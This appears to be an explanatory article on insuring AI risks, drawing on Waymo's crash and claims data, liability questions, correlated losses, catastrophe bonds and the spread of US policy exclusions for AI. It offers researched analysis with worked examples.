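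Nearly half of the 64 crashes involved a Waymo car with nobody inside. An empty taxi has no passenger to injure, which lowers the injury rate even if the driving is no safer. This probably also reduces injury claims against Waymo.

Neither method provides much evidence about deaths. No driverless Waymo car was in a fatal crash in the IIHS data. But at the human rate in those cities, only about 1.1 involvements in fatal crashes would be expected over 50 million miles, and the chance of none would be about one in three. More than four would be expected over 200 million miles, so the mileage is only now becoming large enough to compare death rates.

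Rare, severe crashes matter a great deal to companies and their insurers. Uber's self-driving programme shut down after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, and Cruise's shut down after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in 2023. Waymo's record can't predict how other companies' cars will perform, and most of those companies publish little or no mileage data for calculating a crash rate.

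### Who pays when nobody is driving?

When a careless driver causes a crash, the driver's motor insurer normally pays. If software was driving, the victim may claim against the company that operates the car. That company may then try to recover the money from whoever wrote the software or made a faulty sensor, and the outcome depends on whether a product was defective.

Waymo both develops the software and runs the service, so it is likely to face the claim under either approach. Claims involving privately owned driverless cars would be more complicated. The owner may have skipped a repair, a sensor may have failed, or the software may have made a driving error, and a different insurer could be liable in each case. In *Allianz’s Wyard on motor insurance shifting from drivers to tech risk* (2026), Alexandra Wyard, director of technical underwriting at Allianz UK, also expects driverless cars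 to reshape liability, data and product design.

Fewer claims should mean lower premiums, but not necessarily in the same proportion. If property damage claims fall by 88% and the average claim costs the same, the insurer's expected cost also falls by 88%. If each claim costs twice as much because lawyers and engineers must examine the software, the expected cost falls by only 76%. The claims studies measured only how often claims occurred, so they don't show which figure is more realistic.

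The Swiss Re Institute ranked mobility high for AI risk. Waymo's results do not contradict that ranking, because the institute's researchers tried to measure the harm AI causes and did not subtract the crashes by human drivers that it prevents.

Swiss Re's business side also discussed motor insurance in October 2026, when Intelligent Insurer interviewed Sophia Reich, the company's head of motor, for *Nat cat, autonomy and EVs are reshaping motor insurance risk*. The article's introduction lists data, liability and "systemic exposure" among the questions that autonomy raises. Reich still regards motor insurance as fundamentally about accidents, but she warned that severe weather can turn a diversified set of policies into a large accumulation of losses. Hailstorms in Italy in July 2023, for example, cost motor insurers about €1.3 billion.

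Driverless fleets could create a similar accumulation if one faulty software update reached every car. The Waymo studies cannot show how likely this is, because their Poisson intervals assume that claims occur independently.

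## Can AI exposures be insured, and can insurance make AI safer?

When a driverless taxi hits a parked car, motor insurance should clearly pay. But losses from many other uses of AI may fall on insurers that didn't consider AI when they set their prices.

### Silent AI

The 2024 SONAR report calls these losses "silent", and Swiss Re's *AI – unintended insurance impacts and lessons from “silent cyber”* is about them. For example, a policy that covers an accountant's mistakes normally covers them whatever tools the accountant used. If an AI system caused the mistake, the insurer may have to pay the claim even though the premium included nothing for AI.

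Insurers had already faced this problem with cyber attacks, when they received claims for hacking under property and liability policies they had sold without considering hackers. The best-known case is NotPetya, malware that spread around the world in 2017. The American drugmaker Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under its property policies, and its insurers fought the claim in court for years.

To avoid a repeat, Swiss Re wants underwriters to work through scenarios of specific AI failures and check whether each existing policy would pay. The insurer can then charge for the exposure, rewrite the policy or design a new product. Swiss Re doubts that any single policy will cover every AI risk, and accepts that some of today's assumptions will prove wrong.

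This is reasonable advice, but Swiss Re does not estimate how much silent exposure insurers carry. AI losses may also be harder to recognise than cyber losses. A ransomware attack is obvious, but bad advice from a model can look like ordinary human error, so an insurer may pay AI claims for years without knowing it.

### One faulty product, several policies

Suppose a software company sells 400 clinics an AI tool that recommends drug doses. An update makes the tool recommend doses that are too high for patients with weak kidneys, and some of them fall seriously ill.

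| Policy | Policyholder | Possible claim |
|---|---|---|
| Product liability | Software company | Patients sue over a defective product |
| Professional liability | Clinics | Patients sue doctors who followed the recommendation |
| Directors' and officers' liability | Software company's directors | Shareholders sue because the directors ignored poor test results |
| Cyber | Clinics | Clinics lose income while the tool is switched off |

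The cyber claim may depend on the cause. Some policies pay only if somebody attacked the system, while others also cover accidental failures.

In a passage quoted by Reinsurance News, the Swiss Re Institute warns that faulty algorithms and biased decisions can lead to claims against professionals and company boards. Global Reinsurance reports that the institute is also concerned that losses could accumulate across cyber, liability and business interruption insurance.

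If one insurer covers 40 of the clinics, it might pay $300,000 per clinic for malpractice and $50,000 for lost income, or $14 million in total. If it also insures the software company, it might owe another $10 million for product liability and $5 million for the directors. The update would then cost it $29 million. An insurer that monitors each line of business separately could easily miss this total, since no single line would lose more than $12 million.

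### Does AI pass the tests of insurability?

Insurers often judge a new risk by nine criteria that the actuary Baruch Berliner set out in 1982. Five concern the losses: they should occur randomly, the largest possible loss should be bearable, the average loss should be moderate, there should be enough exposures to learn from, and the buyer should not know far more about the risk than the insurer. Two market criteria require an affordable premium and enough cover to be useful. The last two require that the cover be socially acceptable and legal. A risk that does badly on one criterion may still be insurable, but at a higher price or with narrower cover.

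The Geneva Association (2025), an insurance industry research body, concluded that generative AI challenges Berliner's criteria for insurability in several ways. Swiss Re's 2024 article covers AI more broadly but applies no formal test of insurability. It discusses which existing policies would pay rather than whether an insurer could sustain the cover.

The institute and outside critics agree that insurers have too little loss data on AI. Waymo's claims record is an exception, and it took years of driving to build. An insurer that covers 300 customers for a year without a claim can be 95% confident only that the annual claim rate is below about 1%. For a $1 million loss, a 1% rate implies a premium of $10,000 before expenses, while a 0.1% rate implies $1,000. The insurer cannot tell which rate is closer to the true one, and by the time it has more data, the developer may have replaced the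 model.

**Independence.** A November 2026 study by Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen, described in *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (Cueto, 2026), distinguishes concentration, which arises when companies depend on the same provider or model, from correlation, which arises when separate systems fail in similar ways because they share data, design or assumptions. A company that buys from two AI suppliers has reduced its concentration risk but perhaps not its correlation risk.

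Even a weak correlation between customers' losses can make the number of claims vary much more. If *n* customers each have a probability *p* of a loss, and the correlation between any two customers' losses is *ρ*, the standard deviation of the number of claims is √(*np*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)). With 1,000 customers and a 2% chance of loss, the insurer expects 20 claims. The standard deviation is about 4 claims if losses are independent, but about 32 if the correlation is only 0.05.

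Insurers rely on large numbers of customers to make losses predictable, but selling more policies barely helps here. Growing to 10,000 customers would cut the standard deviation from 22% to 7% of expected claims if losses were independent, but only from 158% to 157% with a correlation of 0.05.

An insurer can limit its maximum loss from one customer by capping what each policy pays, but the total across customers is harder to control. If 10,000 customers each have $5 million of cover and depend on the same model, one fault in that model could lead to claims of up to $50 billion. The insurer can lower the caps, but a hospital that could face a $20 million lawsuit may see little point in buying $1 million of cover.

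**Information held by the buyer.** A Geneva Association survey of businesses found that heavy users of generative AI, and those that had already suffered serious incidents, tended to be more interested in insurance. The association sees a hint of adverse selection, the tendency of riskier customers to buy more cover. If half of the firms in a market expect to lose $2,000 a year and the other half $10,000, an insurer that cannot tell them apart must charge each firm $6,000 to cover its expected claims. Many of the safer firms will refuse, and the price will then rise towards $10,000. But an insurer can ask how heavily a firm uses AI and set the price accordingly. Adverse selection is a problem only when the buyer knows something the insurer can't find out, such as poor results in private tests.

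Courts have not yet settled how to divide responsibility between AI developers and users. An insurer that sells liability cover today may pay claims years later under rules that did not exist when it set the premium. Swiss Re stresses this difficulty in both its 2024 article and its discussion of Europe's new product liability rules.

Demand looks stronger. More than 90% of the businesses in the Geneva Association's survey thought they needed insurance against AI risks, and over two-thirds were willing to pay at least 10% more in premiums for it. Interest was greatest in the United States and China. However, respondents were not committing to buy anything, and a 10% increase on a $50,000 premium is only $5,000, which may not cover the risk.

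AI is too varied for one verdict on whether it is insurable. The Zurich and St. Gallen researchers deal with this by sorting AI risks into four zones, according to how well people understand them and how widely the losses could spread:

- **Limited and understandable losses.** Existing insurance can in principle cover these. A chatbot that quotes one customer the wrong price would be an example.
- **Identifiable causes that affect many companies.** A cloud outage that stops thousands of AI tools would probably belong here.
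- **Errors that are hard to understand.** Nobody can establish how the system reached its decision or who is liable.
- **Systemic risks.** Nobody can determine the scale or causes of the losses in advance.

A risk can move between zones as controls improve or more companies adopt the technology. Drawing on its experience of cyber insurance, Zurich similarly argued in *How do we navigate a safe AI transformation* that the limit of what insurers can cover shifts as they gain data and experience. Driverless taxis have probably become easier to insure, at least for ordinary crashes in cities where they have driven millions of miles.

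### Who could pay for systemic losses?

*The age of interconnected risks*, a study by the Swiss Re Institute and the London School of Economics (LSE) published on 25 September 2026, considers the largest losses. It mapped the risks in large American companies' filings and found that AI was among the most connected. The researchers attribute the growing number of links between risks partly to AI and partly to dependence on supply chains.

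According to Hinton, about 88% of Taiwan's semiconductor plants are in areas of extreme earthquake risk, so one earthquake could delay chips for data centres on several continents. AI could also make other shocks worse. The researchers warn that models which find software vulnerabilities might make critical infrastructure easier to attack. Jón Daníelsson, who directs the LSE's Systemic Risk Centre, worries that institutions using similar models will react to a shock in the same way, before anyone has time to intervene.

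The study proposes combining insurance, public money and capital markets to cover risks too large for private insurers. Willard (2026), in *Interconnected systemic risks highlight need to expand ILS capacity*, reports the case for more insurance-linked securities, or ILS. The best-known type is the catastrophe bond. Investors might put $100 million into a secure account and receive interest plus a premium from an insurer. If a specified disaster occurs before the bond matures, the insurer takes some or all of the money. Otherwise, the investors get it back.

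Catastrophe bonds work well for hurricanes because scientists can model the storms and outsiders can measure them. An AI failure would be harder to define in a contract. Investors also like hurricane bonds because storms have little effect on share prices. A serious AI failure could trigger the bond and hurt technology shares at the same time, and the study recommends that supervisors run stress tests in which AI causes markets to move together. Investors would probably demand a high return for this risk. Swiss Re manages insurance-linked funds, so it would benefit if the market grew.

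The institute does support a role for governments. Hinton reports that it names extreme cyber losses, pandemics and wider failures of critical infrastructure as risks too large for private insurers to cover. An AI-assisted attack on a power grid could qualify, but the list does not include a catastrophe caused by an advanced AI system that escapes human control. A footnote in Swiss Re's 2024 article cites a paper on catastrophic AI risks by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, but the text does not discuss such risks. The Zurich and St. Gallen researchers also think that especially large losses may need public-private schemes like those for terrorism and natural catastrophes.

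### How insurance could make AI safer

Insurers have a financial reason to prevent losses. LawAI, a legal research organisation, argues that they act as private regulators because safer customers let them charge lower premiums and pay fewer claims. Motor insurers, for example, offer safety training and use telematics devices to record how customers drive.

Before agreeing to cover a company's AI system, an insurer could inspect it and might ask who can switch it off, how the company tests updates and whether a person checks important decisions. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, published by the OECD's AI policy observatory, proposes that insurers make good risk management a condition of full cover instead of excluding AI. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* describes an argument by the trade association techUK that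 safer systems should earn lower premiums, which would give companies a reason to improve them.

Insurers also learn from claims. A clinic that receives one bad dose recommendation may treat it as a fluke, but an insurer that hears from six clinics in a week can see that they all installed the same update and warn other clinics.

In 2023, the Canadian company Armilla tried a version of this approach by launching a performance warranty backed by Swiss Re and others. An assessor tests a model, and the warranty pays if the model later falls short of an agreed standard. The backers have a reason to insist on rigorous tests, because lenient ones would cost them money. The weakness is that the parties must choose a measurable standard. A dosing tool could meet a 95% accuracy target and still make fatal mistakes in the other 5% of cases.

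The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re has since described a wider range of products that cover underperforming models, false statements by AI and liability to third parties. It still sees a growing gap between companies' AI exposures and the insurance available to them.

### Why it might not work

To price a safeguard, an insurer has to know how much it reduces losses. Suppose 1% of companies have a serious AI claim each year, and human review halves that rate. An insurer would need to observe about 4,700 companies with human review and 4,700 without it for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Few insurers will have that many comparable AI customers. Insurers could instead study test failures and near misses, which are more common than claims, but they would first have to show that these predict claims.

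Insurance could make companies less careful if premiums don't reflect the precautions they take. Suppose a company has a 2% annual chance of a $10 million loss and could halve that chance by spending $60,000 a year on a safeguard. Without insurance, the safeguard would save the company an average of $100,000 a year, so it is worth buying. If an insurer covers everything above the first $1 million, the company would save only $10,000 a year, which is less than the safeguard costs. The insurer's expected claims would fall by the other $90,000, so an annual premium discount of between $50,000 and $90,000 would leave both better off. But the insurer will offer the discount only if it believes that the safeguard works.

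Competition may also weaken insurers' demands. If one insurer insists on an expensive audit, a rival can win the customer by asking for only a short questionnaire. Swiss Re reports that cyber insurance rates are falling, which suggests that customers are in a strong bargaining position, though it does not prove that insurers have relaxed their conditions.

The more immediate problem in American liability insurance is that insurers are withdrawing coverage for AI. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers asked state regulators to let them exclude AI-related damage from general liability policies. Regulators approved more than 80% of the requests, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, and exclusions began to take effect in January 2026. Policies therefore address AI explicitly more often than they did when Swiss Re wrote its 2024 article.

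The exclusions differ in breadth. P&C Insurance Executive Intelligence, an industry newsletter, describes an optional standard clause that removes cover for injury and damage arising from generative AI. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed a broader exclusion for directors' and professional liability policies. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that Berkley's wording applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Read literally, that could affect a claim against an engineer who used a chatbot to summarise a building code. AIG also asked for permission to exclude AI claims, but told regulators it had no immediate plans to use the exclusion.

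A policyholder remains legally responsible for harm that its insurance excludes. If a company with $2 million in assets causes $10 million of harm and has no insurance, its victims may recover $2 million at most. A large company that must pay for its own mistakes has a strong reason to avoid them, but a small one can lose no more than it owns, so the threat of a much larger judgment gives it little extra reason to be careful. Governments could require such companies to carry insurance, as most do for drivers, but only if insurers were willing to sell it.

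Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, sees insurers' withdrawal from AI mainly as an economic problem. Writing for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, he proposes four policy changes to build an American insurance market that speeds up AI adoption. That goal only partly overlaps with safety. Insurance that helps careful companies adopt AI could reduce harm, but cheap cover with few conditions would also speed up adoption.

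Not all insurers are retreating from AI cover. Cueto cites a Reuters report from August 2026 that cyber insurers, including QBE, MSIG and Beazley, were mostly clarifying how their policies apply to AI, with fewer adding exclusions. Such clarification is close to what Swiss Re recommended in 2024. A company could therefore lose its AI cover under a general liability policy and keep it under a cyber policy, though the cyber policy may not pay for a patient's injuries.

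The Zurich and St. Gallen researchers treat new exclusions, higher premiums, lower limits and heavier documentation requirements as possible early signs that a risk is becoming unmanageable. Their evidence is limited, since 36 of the 50 people they interviewed were Zurich executives. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) also notes that they did not measure how often systemic failures occur or what those failures cost. Insurers may also exclude a risk more because they cannot estimate it than because it is large. An insurer that cannot tell a 0.1% risk from a 1% risk has good reason to refuse both, which leaves customers with safe AI uninsured too.
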